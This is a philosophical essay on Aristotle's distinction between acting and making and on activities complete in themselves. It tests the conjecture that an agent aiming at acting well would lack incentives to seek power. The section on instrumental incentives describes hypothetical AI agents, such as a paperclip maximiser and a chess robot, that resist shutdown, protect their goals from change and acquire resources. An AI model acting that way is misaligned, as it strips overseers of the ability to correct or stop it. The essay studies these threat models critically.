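# Aristotle's distinction between praxis and poiesis as a model of agency without outcome goals

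## What did Aristotle mean by praxis and poiesis, and what have they to do with seeking power?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his treatise on the good human life, Aristotle distinguished praxis (doing, usually translated as "action") from poiesis ("making" or "production"). The point of building a ship is the ship, while the point of keeping a promise, on Aristotle's account, is to act well rather than to produce something further. He used the distinction to show that knowing how to live is a different kind of knowledge from knowing how to produce things.

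Writers on advanced AI often model an agent as having a goal, which is some state of the world, and count its actions as good so far as they bring that state about. Several of them argue that nearly any capable agent of this kind would have reasons to gather resources, gain power and keep others from stopping it, whatever its goal. Praxis seems to be a kind of agency that doesn't fit this model, so perhaps an agent that lived by it would lack those reasons.

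### Two kinds of end

For Aristotle, an end is whatever an activity is for. The *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with the remark that every craft, inquiry, action and pursuit seems to aim at some good. Aristotle then says that some ends are themselves activities, while others are works apart from the activities that produce them, such as health for medicine, a ship for shipbuilding, victory for generalship and wealth for household management. He adds that such a work is by nature better than the activity that produces it. Presumably this is because the activity gets its worth from the work. If a shipbuilder hammers only to make a hull, he would lose nothing by getting the same hull with half the hammering.

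Some ends also serve further ends. People make bridles for riding, and cavalry ride to win battles. Aristotle argues that this chain must stop somewhere, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be "empty and vain". He holds that nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything further, as they do things like wealth and flutes.

Aristotle uses his terms more loosely here than he does later. In this opening chapter the word praxis covers shipbuilding too, since he speaks of ends that lie beyond the *actions*. Ergon, the word for a work, is just as broad. In the notes to their translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Robert Bartlett and Susan Collins give "work", "product", "task" and "deed" as possible translations. Aristotle does not strictly distinguish acting from making until Book VI.

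### Acting and making

Book VI deals with the virtues of thought. Acting and making both concern things that can turn out one way or another, since nobody deliberates about what must be so. But Aristotle says they differ in kind and neither is part of the other.

Making and action differ because they have different kinds of ends. Aristotle argues in chapter 2 that thought produces movement only when it aims at an end. Anyone who makes something makes it for a further purpose, as a ship is made for trading, fishing or fighting, so the thing made is an end only in relation to something else. What a person does can be an end without qualification, because acting well is an end and desire aims at it. In chapter 5 he says that making has an end other than itself and action does not, for "good action itself is its end". The Greek for good action is eupraxia, and Bartlett and Collins point out in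 their notes to Aristotle that the related phrase eu prattein primarily means to act well and by extension to fare well. The Greek therefore already suggests that people who act well will do well in life.

Making therefore always takes place within somebody's action. A shipbuilder uses his craft to judge whether a joint will hold, but not to decide whether he should build a warship for a particular customer. If he decides that badly, he has acted badly, even if the hull is sound. This seems to be what Aristotle means when he writes that practical thought rules productive thought as well.

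The distinction between praxis and poiesis is not entirely clear-cut, because many deeds seem to be done both for their own sake and for a result. It also closely resembles Aristotle's distinction between energeia, an activity that is complete at every moment, such as seeing, and kinesis, a process that is incomplete until it reaches its end point, such as building a house.

### The shipbuilder and the promise

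Making and acting each have their own kind of knowledge. The knowledge used in making is techne, which translators render as craft or art, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*. Aristotle defines it as a reasoned capacity to make things, and his example is architecture. The knowledge used in acting is phronesis, or practical wisdom, a true and reasoned capacity to act in matters of what is good or bad for human beings. Someone with phronesis deliberates well about living well in general, not just about a part of it such as health or strength. Aristotle's example is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, whom people considered practically wise because he could see what was good for himself and for others.

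A shipbuilder with a commission reasons backward from the ship the customer ordered, working out what hull the cargo needs and then what timbers the hull needs. An inspector judges her work by looking at the ship. He needn't know whether she built it out of love for the trade or to pay off a gambling debt, because the ship is the same either way.

A modern example is a man who has promised to sit with a sick friend on Thursday. If a more amusing invitation arrives that day, he has to see that the promise still binds him. He may also have to work out what keeping it amounts to if the friend is asleep or wants to be left alone. Keeping the promise leaves no product to inspect the next day. His reasons also matter. He might have gone only because he hoped for a place in the friend's will, and Aristotle allows in chapter 12 that people can do just acts without being just, if they do them unwillingly,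 in ignorance or for some ulterior reason. To be good, a person has to choose the acts and do them for their own sake.

Praxis and poiesis, or acting and making, also differ in whether doing them faster is better. *Praxis and Poesis in Aristotle's Practical Philosophy* treats time as a measure of efficiency, which applies to making. A shipbuilder does better by delivering the same ship in half the time, but a friend probably doesn't do better by getting through a visit in half the time. The article also claims that the ancient Greeks thought it immoral to act as a means to an end. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which presents medicine and shipbuilding as ordinary pursuits that aim at a good.

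Aristotle distinguishes craft knowledge from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate mistakes with unintended ones. In a craft, he writes, the person who errs willingly is preferable to the one who errs without meaning to, while in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A shipbuilder who cuts a bad joint on purpose, to show an apprentice how joints fail, is displaying her command of the craft. But a man who breaks his promise on purpose is worse than one who breaks it because he mixed up the days.

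The test works because a craft equips people to reach an end and leaves them free to use the skill or not, whereas phronesis, or practical wisdom, includes getting the end right. Aristotle calls the mere ability to achieve whatever end a person has set "cleverness". He praises it when the end is noble and calls it mere smartness when the end is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but he thinks nobody can be practically wise without also being good.

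### "Life is action"

In the *Politics*, his treatise on the city-state, Aristotle extends the distinction to life as a whole, saying that life is praxis and not poiesis. He says this in a defence of slavery, while classifying the property of a household. A shuttle is an instrument of production because a weaver makes cloth with it, while a garment or a bed is an instrument of action because people simply use it. He classes the slave as a living possession and reasons that, since life is action, the slave is a servant of action. In the next chapter he claims that some people are slaves by nature, and that slavery is both beneficial and right for them.

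The argument in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* rests on the ends of making and acting, so it does not depend on Aristotle's remark in the *Politics* that life is praxis. The remark adds no support for the distinction either, because he asserts it without argument. The passage matters for the question of power because the life of praxis it describes uses instruments, and one of them is a slave, a person under someone else's control. So the remark is poor evidence that agents who live by praxis make few demands on others.

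### Why a goal can give reasons to seek power

An agent whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible has a reason to acquire steel, because more steel means more paperclips, and a reason to acquire money or influence with which to get steel. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off and to keep its goal from being changed, because either would lead to fewer paperclips. It need not care about steel, influence or its own existence for their own sake. The reasoning doesn't depend on anything special about paperclips, and an agent that collected stamps without limit would have much the same reasons.

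Reasons of this kind are instrumental incentives, reasons to gain or keep something because it helps towards a further goal. The paperclip goal is a product goal, meaning a goal of bringing about some state of the world through the agent's activity. It is also open-ended, because no finite number of paperclips completes it and one more always counts as better.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. His best-known illustration, which he used in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on that paper, is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so by its own standard of value it should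 act to prevent that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, better technology and more resources, raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He noted that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so serves almost everyone's goals.

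Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he holds that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. Aristotle could agree, since this is close to what he calls cleverness, but he denies that phronesis (practical wisdom) could go with any goal. The two views are therefore compatible, and a very capable agent might have great cleverness and no phronesis.

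Limiting an agent's goal gives less protection against power-seeking than it appears to. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips and which maximises expected utility, meaning that it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. After making the 32nd paperclip, the agent still can't be completely certain that it has made 32 that meet the specification. Each further check makes success slightly more probable, so the agent keeps checking, and keeps gathering resources to check with, as long as no alternative has higher expected utility. A modest product goal can therefore create the same incentives as an open-ended one, though only for an agent of this design that has no better option.

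Others doubt that the incentives are as general as Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to ask which choices rationality alone would make more likely than chance. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires, and having more choices later on, but no general bias towards survival or resources. One reason is that a thing can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but trying to become one makes sense for few of them. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery.

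Gallow's result counts against the claim that nearly every goal leads to a search for power. It doesn't change the case of the paperclip agent, because that agent's goal was not drawn at random, and extra steel serves it at almost every stage. The result also makes it more reasonable to ask which kinds of goal create incentives to seek power.

### The conjecture

Aristotle's distinction suggests an answer to that question. If the trouble comes from wanting the world to contain more and more of something, an agent whose end is acting well may be free of it. As a short argument:

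1. Instrumental incentives come from open-ended product goals.
2. An agent organised as praxis has no product goals.
3. So an agent organised as praxis lacks those incentives.

A similar hope motivates some recent proposals for AI, such as the "praxis-based" values of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* and the virtue-ethical agents of The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that the incentives come from product goals alone. Otherwise, an agent without product goals could still have those incentives. Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips shows that "open-ended" is too narrow, but this doesn't defeat the argument, because premise 2 rules out product goals of every size. Other sources of the same incentives would be a more serious problem.

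There is some reason to expect instrumental goals even in an agent that aims at acting well rather than at making a product. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such goals through Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity: achieving an end requires certain conditions, as building a house requires timber or bricks. Fourie's subject is AI systems as artefacts whose ends designers and users impose, but hypothetical necessity does not require the end to be a product. Acting well is also an end, and it may have conditions of its own. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether acting well requires wealth and power. It also depends on whether an activity with no finishing point ever gives a reason to stop, because an agent with a reason to carry on for ever has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if it produces nothing.

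Premise 2 raises different problems. To say that an agent has no product goals, we need to know what makes an activity complete in itself, so that its end is not some later state of affairs. We also need to know whether an agent can do a single deed both for its own sake and for a result. If it can, an agent organised as praxis may still have product goals alongside its other reasons. Finally, we need to know what changes when good acts are added up. An agent that tried to bring about as many kept promises as possible would have a goal with much the same structure as the paperclip goal.

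Premise 2 also assumes that there could be an agent organised as praxis. If Aristotle is right, people sometimes act this way. Whether engineers could organise an AI system around acting well is a separate question, and the argument applies to machines only if they could. The conclusion that such an agent would not seek power or survival requires both premises to be true of the same agent at the same time.

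## What makes an activity complete in itself?

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes activities that contain their own end from processes that do not. He does so in eighteen compressed lines of Book Theta, chapter 6 (1048b18–35). The Greek is corrupt in places and some manuscripts lack the passage, but most modern discussions of the subject begin there.

Book Theta is about potentiality and actuality, or energeia, a word Aristotle probably coined from ergon ("work") and which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* translates as "being-at-work". Earlier in the chapter he declines to define it and gives pairs of examples instead. Someone who is building is related to someone who can build as a waking person is to a sleeping one, or as someone who is seeing is to someone who has sight but whose eyes are shut. Building is an energeia in this broad sense, but not in the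 narrower sense he uses later in the chapter.

### The test by tenses

Aristotle begins with actions that have a limit, such as slimming. While people are slimming, their bodies have not yet reached the state that slimming is for. He concludes that slimming is not an action, or at least not a complete one, because it is not an end. But "that movement in which the end is present is ...". He first uses the Greek word for action, praxis, loosely enough to include slimming, and by the end of the sentence he has narrowed it so that only a doing that contains its end fully counts as praxis.

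He then gives a way of telling the two apart, which commentators call the tense test. Anyone who is seeing something, he writes, has at the same time seen it, and he says the same of understanding and thinking. But someone who is learning a thing has not yet learnt it, and someone who is recovering from an illness has not yet recovered. Once a child knows the alphabet, for example, she is no longer learning it.

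Aristotle groups living well and being happy with seeing, because living well doesn't have to stop at some point, as slimming does when the person is thin. He calls these activities energeiai and the others kineseis, or "movements". Slimming, learning, walking and building are his examples of movements, and he says they are all incomplete. He adds that what is moving is different from what has moved, whereas the same thing sees and has seen.

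Aristotle gives three marks of an energeia in these lines: its end is present in it, a person who is doing it has already done it, and it doesn't have to stop. He treats them as equivalent, and in his own examples they do go together. Someone who is slimming aims at a thin body, doesn't have it yet, and stops on getting it. A person who is simply looking at something isn't waiting for a result, so we can already say that she has seen it, and her looking never has to stop because it has succeeded. It is less clear whether the marks go together in other cases, and Aristotle doesn't consider that question here.

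### Building a temple

Aristotle draws a similar contrast in Book X, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argues that pleasure is not a process. Seeing, he says, is complete (some translators write "perfect") at any moment, because it lacks nothing that could come later and complete its form. An activity's form is what makes it the kind of activity it is. He says pleasure is the same, because no pleasure has to last longer for its form to be complete.

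Workers building a temple fit the stones together, flute the columns, lay the base and carve the triglyphs, the grooved blocks above the columns. Each of these jobs makes only a part of the temple, and each differs in kind from the others and from the making of the whole. Building is therefore complete only over the whole time it takes, or at the moment when the workers finish. If they stop after the base, they have only laid a base, whereas someone who looks at the finished temple for a minute instead of an hour has still looked at it.

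This also explains why Aristotle counts walking as a movement, which seems odd at first. He is thinking of a walk from one place to another. The two halves of a racecourse have different starting and finishing points, so covering one half is different from covering the other half or the whole course. Avaria Decombe (2025), in *Controversias en la recepción analítica de Metafísica IX 6 1048b18-35*, a survey of the English-language debate, reports Aryeh Kosman's contrast between walking from Anaheim to Azusa and strolling, which has no destination. The contrast seems right as a reading of Aristotle, but it means that the same steps along the same road can be a movement or something else, depending on whether the walker has a destination.

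The *Ethics* also supplies a test based on speed rather than tense. As the editor W. D. Ross noted, Aristotle holds that people can start an energeia quickly or slowly but can't engage in one quickly or slowly. For example, a crew can build a temple quickly, and a visitor can quickly catch sight of it, but the visitor can't see it quickly.

An energeia is complete at every moment, but it can still stop for reasons other than reaching its goal. Aristotle says that nobody is pleased continuously because human beings get tired. Whether an energeia's completeness means that a longer one is no better than a shorter one is a separate question.

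### Hearing a symphony

The modern argument about the test goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who grouped seeing with verbs of achievement such as winning a race. On his view, I have seen a thing as soon as I see it, and whatever I do afterwards is inspecting it or gazing at it. J. L. Ackrill objected in a 1965 article that this gets Aristotle wrong, because it makes seeing instantaneous, whereas for Aristotle we can go on seeing. Ackrill thought the important question was whether an activity's own character limits how long it can continue.

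But Ackrill also found that the tense test gives awkward results. Someone halfway through a symphony is hearing it but has not yet heard it, so by this test hearing a symphony is a process like building, although hearing ought to belong with seeing. By the same test, walking is complete in itself, because someone who is walking by a river has already walked, but Aristotle lists walking as a movement.

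Kosman answers the musical case by arguing that a listener can have thoroughly enjoyed a symphony without having enjoyed the whole of it, because the enjoyment is all there at any point, whereas nobody can have thoroughly built a house without having built the whole house. He treats sight in the same way. When an observer watches a man fall down the stairs, the fall has stages, and the man is in a different place at each of them, but the observer's seeing is the same from the top step to the bottom. Someone might object that the observer hasn't seen the man fall until he reaches the bottom, but Kosman replies that this confuses the seeing with the fall.

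The test is convincing for seeing and for enjoyment, but less so for hearing. A listener who walks out after the slow movement has heard music, and may have enjoyed it, but hasn't heard the symphony. The hearing is complete only if we describe it as hearing music rather than as hearing the symphony. If we allow that, we can redescribe building in a similar way, because a builder halfway through a house has already built something, perhaps a wall. The test therefore seems to sort descriptions of activities rather than the activities themselves.

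Jonathan Beere, another scholar whom Avaria Decombe discusses, thinks that Aristotle never meant the talk of tenses as a sorting device, and that it only restates the idea that an energeia is identical with its own end. Winning a race worries him because it also seems identical with its end, yet nobody can go on winning a race that is over. He answers that winning isn't an action in addition to running, but what happens when one of the runners finishes first.

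Some of the trouble comes from translation. In English, "she has seen it" suggests that she saw it in the past, while the Greek perfect marks an action as complete, whether or not it is still going on. Burnyeat argues in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* (2022, first published in 2008) that Aristotle is interested in aspect, the way a verb presents an action as under way or as complete, and not in tense. This answers the objection that "has lived" can't imply "is living" because someone who has lived may now be dead. That is true of the English perfect, but in the sense Aristotle needs, "has lived" does imply "is living". Translation doesn't explain the problem with the symphony, though, because a listener in the middle of the second movement hasn't yet heard all of it.

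### Does the passage belong in Book Theta?

Burnyeat accepts that Aristotle wrote the eighteen lines, but his main claim is that Aristotle did not write them for Book Theta. He argues that they entered the text from a note in somebody's margin, and he thinks they probably come from a discussion of ethics. The lines are missing from one of the two families of manuscripts. The rest of the chapter is about what it is for a thing to be in actuality, while these lines are about which doings are actualities. Building counts as an actuality earlier in the chapter but not in these lines.

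He calls the passage "a freak performance" and concludes that readers should not import its distinction into other works, including Book X of the *Ethics*. He points out that the lines about the temple in Book X do not use the word energeia or appeal to the tenses. Ackrill and Kosman, however, take those lines to be a real parallel.

Francisco Gonzalez answered Burnyeat in 2019 in *Being as Activity*, where he argues that none of the arguments against the passage holds up. In his view, Book Theta needs the passage because it connects energeia with being an end. The *Metaphysics* as a whole needs it too, since Aristotle goes on to describe the highest being as an unmoved mover, which he can do only if there is a kind of activity that is not a change. On building, Gonzalez supports a reply from Kosman. Earlier in the chapter Aristotle mentions building as the exercise of a builder's ability,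 and in the disputed lines he mentions it as a process that ends in a house. The same job can be both, since the bricks change stage by stage while the builder's skill is in use and doesn't change.

Some scholars of Book Theta give these lines less weight. In *Dynamis and Energeia in Aristotle's Metaphysics*, Unlu argues that the key to the book's structure is an analogy between the potentiality and actuality involved in doing and undergoing and the potentiality and actuality of substances, rather than the difference between activities that include their end and activities that don't. Debate over the text continues in the journal *Aristotelica*, which has published a further article by Gonzalez on how ancient readers understood the passage and a response by Silvia Fazzo.

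Chame (2022), in *The Non-kinetic Origins of Aristotle's Concept of Ἐνέργεια*, argues that Aristotle distinguished from early on between activities that contain their end and those that produce something separate. In the *Protrepticus*, an early work, Aristotle says that the art of building produces something different from itself, a house, and denies that thinking is productive in this way. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that the work of the builder's art is the house and not the building of it, whereas the work of sight is simply seeing. He repeats the point in Chapter 8 of *Metaphysics* Theta, adding that building takes place in the house under construction, while seeing takes place in the person who sees. Chame concludes that energeia first meant an activity that contains its end, and that Aristotle applied the word to processes only in a secondary way.

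Others, among them Stephen Menn, think that the early Aristotle described all activity as movement. There is some evidence for this in the *Protrepticus*, which at one point calls being awake a *kinesis* (movement). Chame attributes this to the newness of the vocabulary, which is possible but not obviously right. The claim about the first meaning of *energeia* is therefore less secure than the claim that Aristotle sorts activities by their ends in several works, including at the opening of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A 1981 dissertation, *The 'Energeia-Kinesis' Distinction and Aristotle's Theory of Action*, also treats the role of the end as the key to both concepts.

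The tense test has much less textual support than the appeal to ends. Burnyeat found that Aristotle remarks elsewhere that we see and have seen at the same time, but uses this to decide what counts as an energeia only in Theta 6. An account of praxis based on the tense test therefore depends on the most isolated passage in the dispute, unlike one based on ends.

### Repaying a debt

Seeing passes every test so far. A woman who is looking at the harbour has already seen it, and if she turns away, nothing is left unfinished. She may be looking for a ship she expects, but Aristotle remarks in the *Protrepticus* that sight would be worth choosing even if nothing came of it except seeing. Building a house fails them all. The builder hasn't built the house until it is finished, the work then has to stop, and its purpose is the house.

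Suppose a woman owes her neighbour thirty silver coins and has agreed to pay him back in three instalments. After the first instalment she is repaying the debt but has not repaid it, so by the tense test repaying a debt is a movement, just as building is. The repayment also has stages, can go quickly or slowly, and must stop once she has paid the last coin, because no debt remains.

But by Book VI of the *Ethics* it is praxis. What makes the repayment good is that she acts justly, giving back what she owes because she owes it, and Aristotle says there that good action is itself the end. If a stranger left thirty coins at the neighbour's door by mistake, the neighbour would be exactly as well off, and the woman would have done nothing. This is not how things stand with a product. A customer who wants a hull has what he wanted if an equally good hull turns up by accident. (She presumably also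 wants her neighbour to have the money, and how one deed can have two ends is a further problem.)

The same piece of work can be both making and acting. Avaria Decombe suggests the case of someone who settles a debt by repairing an artefact. The repair is production and its end is the mended object, while settling the debt is a moral action. If that is right, then when Aristotle says that neither acting nor making is part of the other, he must be distinguishing two kinds of end that one event can serve, not two kinds of event that never overlap.

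Someone defending the tense test for praxis could say that "repaying" is the wrong description of what the woman does. Repaying is a process, but acting justly isn't, and while she hands over the first instalment she is acting justly and has acted justly. Aristotle gives this some support, since he classes living well with seeing. Chame reports Carlo Natali's view that human action always consists of movements but that some actions are more than the sum of them. Natali finds in another book of the *Metaphysics* a contrast between actions that occur *with* movement and actions that occur *through* it. On this view, repaying a debt would occur with the movement of coins but would not be identical to it.

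People who don't finish a just action are a difficult case. Suppose two borrowers each pay only the first instalment of a debt. One is robbed of the rest of the money on her way to pay it, and we would probably say that she acted well as far as she could. The other changes his mind and spends the rest on a horse. It would be strange to say that he acted justly for a third of the time and that his just action was complete while it lasted. We could treat his first payment as a just act and his later refusal as a separate, unjust one. But a single payment is also a small process, and a man who has counted out half the coins hasn't yet made it. Living well may be complete at every moment, but particular just deeds mostly aren't, because they consist in carrying something through.

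### Two meanings of "complete"

An activity can be complete in two senses. It may have no finishing point, so that it never has to stop because it has reached its goal. Or it may have no further end, so that a person who does it well has already achieved what it is for. Aristotle's standard examples don't separate these senses, because seeing is complete in both and building in neither. Repaying a debt does separate them, because it has a finishing point but no end beyond acting well.

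The remaining combination is an activity that has a further end but no finishing point, as when an agent tries to make as many paperclips as possible.

| | No end beyond the activity | An end beyond the activity |
|---|---|---|
| **No finishing point** | Seeing | Making as many paperclips as possible |
| **A finishing point** | Repaying a debt | Building a house |

The paperclip agent passes a version of the tense test, since it is making paperclips and has already made paperclips. Aristotle could reasonably answer that making any one paperclip is a process that ends in the paperclip, and that the agent never has all that it is after. Seeing has no finishing point because it is already complete, while the agent's work has none because there are always more paperclips to make. Since neither activity has to stop, we have to explain the difference by saying where the end, or goal, of each lies.

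The conjecture that an agent organised as praxis would have no reasons to seek power depends on the premise that such an agent has no product goals. For that premise to hold, praxis must be complete in the sense that it serves no further end, but it does not matter whether praxis has a finishing point.

The other sense of "complete" supports the conjecture for some activities at most. If praxis is complete at every moment, an agent that lives by it already has, at each moment, everything it is acting for, so switching it off would take nothing from it and more resources would add nothing. This may be plausible for an agent that only looks at the harbour, but it is false of the woman who has paid one instalment out of three. She has a reason to keep the rest of the money, and to stay alive and free until she has handed it over. These reasons are modest and lapse when she has cleared the debt,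 but they are still instrumental incentives, and they arise within a deed whose end is acting well.

Readers who come to *Metaphysics* Theta 6 from Book VI of the *Ethics* can mistake having no end beyond acting well for being complete at every moment. The mistake is natural because Aristotle uses the word *praxis* in Theta 6 for a doing that contains its end, gives living well as an example, and applies the tense test to all his examples. If Burnyeat is right, these readers are also combining texts that Aristotle never meant to be combined.

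Someone could save the argument by restricting it to agents whose every activity is like seeing, perhaps because they only contemplate. Such an agent would have no unfinished actions to protect, although it might still have a reason to continue contemplating. But it would also make no promises and pay no debts, and its life would lack most of what Aristotle discusses as praxis.

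## Can one deed be both done for its own sake and done for a result?

A woman who repays her neighbour because she owes him money presumably also wants him to have it. Ackrill raises a puzzle about such deeds in *Aristotle on Action* (1978), using the example of a man who pays off a debt by mending his neighbour's fence. Paying a debt is praxis, because it is a way of acting justly, and mending a fence is poiesis, because its end is a sound fence. Here the same work does both, but Aristotle says that neither acting nor making is part of the other, so it is unclear which the man is doing.

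### Choosing an act for itself

In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just things, since anyone who does just things would seem to be just already. He answers that even in crafts a good result doesn't prove skill, because someone can write a correct sentence by luck or by following instructions. He adds that virtues differ from crafts. The products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough that they turn out a certain way. To act justly, a person must also know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state of character.

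The requirement to choose an act for its own sake seems to conflict with doing it for a result. *Aristotle on Choosing Virtuous Action for its Own Sake* (2015) starts from the natural assumption that an act worth choosing for itself would still be worth choosing if nothing further came of it. Few just or brave deeds seem to meet this condition. Nobody would mend a fence that was already sound, or give away much of their wealth if it helped no one.

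Aristotle makes this question harder in Book X, chapter 7, where he argues that the happiest life is one of contemplation, which means thinking about truths one already knows. He says people love contemplation for itself alone because it produces nothing further, whereas we gain something from practical activities apart from the action. His clearest example is war, which we wage in order to live in peace. A man who made enemies of his friends just to have battles would seem utterly bloodthirsty. Politics also aims at something beyond itself, such as power, honours or the happiness of the citizens. Aristotle thinks political and military actions are the finest of all virtuous actions, but he still denies that they are worth choosing for their own sake.

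One chapter earlier, Aristotle appears to say the opposite, that doing fine and good things is choiceworthy for its own sake. ("Fine" translates *kalon*, also translated "noble", which is what a brave person faces danger for.) Some commentators conclude from chapter 7 that happiness, strictly speaking, is only contemplation. If they are right, even the best political life is for the sake of something else, and eupraxia is not a final end.

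Choosing one thing in both ways is not an outright contradiction. Aristotle says in Book I that we choose honour, pleasure and every virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. But Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, argues that a substantive difficulty remains. If a brave deed is worth doing because it saves the city, it is hard to see how doing it could be part of the brave person's own happiness. If it is worth doing because it is part of her happiness, she seems to be fighting for herself and treating the city's danger merely as an opportunity to do so.

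The remark about the bloodthirsty man is a useful check on any solution. A soldier who wanted wars so that he could be brave in them would be worse than one who wished there were no wars. So choosing a brave act for its own sake can't mean wanting occasions for it.

### One piece of work, two descriptions

Ackrill suggested, roughly, that the answer depends on how we describe the deed. An onlooker could correctly describe the man as hammering, as mending a fence, or as paying what he owes. Described as mending a fence, he is making something, but described as paying what he owes, he is acting, and he chooses the act for itself in the sense that he does it because it is just. Ackrill did not think Aristotle had worked this out, and he complained that Aristotle never gave sustained attention to what an action is.

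Aristotle does have the materials for such a view. In the *Physics* he says that teaching and learning are one change, although what it is to teach differs from what it is to learn, just as the road from Thebes to Athens is the same as the road from Athens to Thebes. In the same way, the movement of the woman's coins and her act of justice could be one event with two definitions.

This helps with Aristotle's claim that neither acting nor making is part of the other, but it doesn't get rid of the result. The woman acts justly under the description "repaying her neighbour", which already includes a result, because she hasn't repaid him if he hasn't got the money. If she does it because it is just, we can still ask what makes it just, and the answer seems to depend partly on where the coins end up.

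A stricter view is that the man with the hammer does two things at once, using the same movements, and that the mending and the paying each have their own end. In *Aristotle's Philosophy of Action*, David Charles takes Aristotle to distinguish processes by more than the movements involved, which favours this view. But the two acts are very closely tied, since rain that stops the mending at the second post also stops the paying, and the man can continue paying only by mending. Counting two acts also doesn't explain how he can choose the paying for its own sake while caring whether the fence stands up.

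Terence Irwin, in a review of Charles's book, proposed instead that one action can be praxis because of some of its properties and poiesis because of others. On this view the woman wants to act justly and also wants her neighbour to have the money, and her one deed serves both ends. This seems true but incomplete. Suppose she could pay him sooner by taking the coins from her sister's purse. Her wish that he have the money would give her a reason to take them, and her wish to act justly would give her a reason not to. If these are two separate wishes, she has to weigh one against the other, and a large or urgent enough debt might lead her to steal. Aristotle's just person doesn't seem to have to weigh them this way.

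### The result as part of the deed

Jennifer Whiting accepts that a virtuous act can have both kinds of property, but she connects them more closely in *Eudaimonia, External Results, and Choosing Virtuous Actions for Themselves* (2002). Hirji reports that Whiting compares choosing an act for itself with loving a friend for herself. Choosing an act for itself means choosing it for the features that make it the kind of act it is, and in a virtuous act these include the good it is intended to do. A generous person gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, and this giving is right largely because it benefits them. A donor who didn't care whether her gift helped anyone would not be choosing generosity for its own sake.

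On this account, the woman chooses to repay her neighbour, and repaying him is getting his money back to him, so her wish that he have it is not an extra motive alongside her justice. *Aristotle and Praxis* (2010) makes a similar point about trying to save a drowning child, an act we can't logically separate from the result the rescuer intends. A swimmer who made the same strokes with no thought of reaching the child would be doing something else. The account also passes the test of the bloodthirsty man, because a soldier can choose to defend his city for its own sake without wanting anyone to attack it.

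The obvious objection is that the act now seems to get its worth from the intended good, as a shipbuilder's work gets its worth from the ship. Shipbuilding, too, is the kind of work it is because of its aim. If that doesn't make shipbuilding an end in itself, we need to explain why it makes repaying a debt one.

*Aristotle on Choosing Virtuous Action for its Own Sake* rejects both Ackrill's and Whiting's answers, and links the choiceworthiness of virtuous acts to their pleasure, nobility and beauty. This view has the advantage that an act could have these qualities even when it fails. But a woman who repaid her debts because doing so was beautiful would seem to have forgotten the neighbour she owes. The beauty presumably comes from the act's being just, so we would still have to explain what makes it just.

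### Just acts and acting justly

Hirji accepts much of Whiting's view and answers the shipbuilding objection by distinguishing a virtuous action from acting virtuously. A virtuous action is good because of the results it aims at. Acting virtuously means doing such an action from a virtuous character, under the three conditions of Book II, and this is an end in itself. Hirji explains that a person who acts virtuously fully exercises practical reason, and Aristotle locates the human good in the excellent exercise of reason. Unlike a craft, whose point is the quality of its products, a virtue is not just a means of reliably producing actions of a certain kind.

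Hirji's example of the difference is an unjust man who distributes resources exactly as justice requires, to curry favour with people in power. The distribution aims at giving people what they are due, so it is a just action whatever the man's own motive, but he doesn't act justly. Similarly, a debtor who pays on time only to protect her credit does a just action without acting justly.

Hirji holds that acting virtuously still depends on results, because character and phronesis are capacities for doing good things and not merely for recognising them. A person can exercise them only by doing particular deeds that aim at particular goods. For example, a generous woman builds a house for someone in need so that this person can have a house. If she cared about the house only as a means to her own happiness, she would be mistaken about why it is worth building, so she would neither act virtuously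 nor achieve that happiness. Whiting had worried that a virtuous person who thinks of her own happiness at such a moment has "one thought too many". Hirji allows the thought, so long as it isn't what makes the house seem worth building.

This lets Hirji read the chapter on war as a comparison of what contemplation and virtue each need. Someone who has knowledge can contemplate if nothing interferes, whereas a courageous person can exercise courage only in deeds that aim at something further, such as the safety of the city. On this reading, the chapter doesn't show that acting bravely is merely a means.

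Scholars disagree about the distinction between just actions and acting justly. On the reading that Hirji calls deflationary, a just act by someone who isn't just is just only in a loose sense. Book V gives this reading some support, since Aristotle says there that a man who returns a deposit unwillingly, out of fear, neither does what is just nor acts justly, except incidentally. But the debtor who wants good credit isn't unwilling, so the passage doesn't settle her case. Hirji's own reading makes better sense of the comparison with grammar, where a sentence can be correct whoever wrote it.

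### Does justice need a good result?

Whiting and Hirji both explain just acts by the good they aim at, such as the stability of the city, but the German philosopher Anselm Müller does not. According to Hlobil, in *Having the Meaning of Life in View*, Müller distinguishes virtues by the kind of reason that moves people who have them. Benevolence is "purpose-oriented", because a benevolent person acts to meet a need. Justice and gratitude are "occasion-oriented", because they respond to something already given, such as a right or a past favour. Müller says that a just act must not depend on the prospect of achieving anything.

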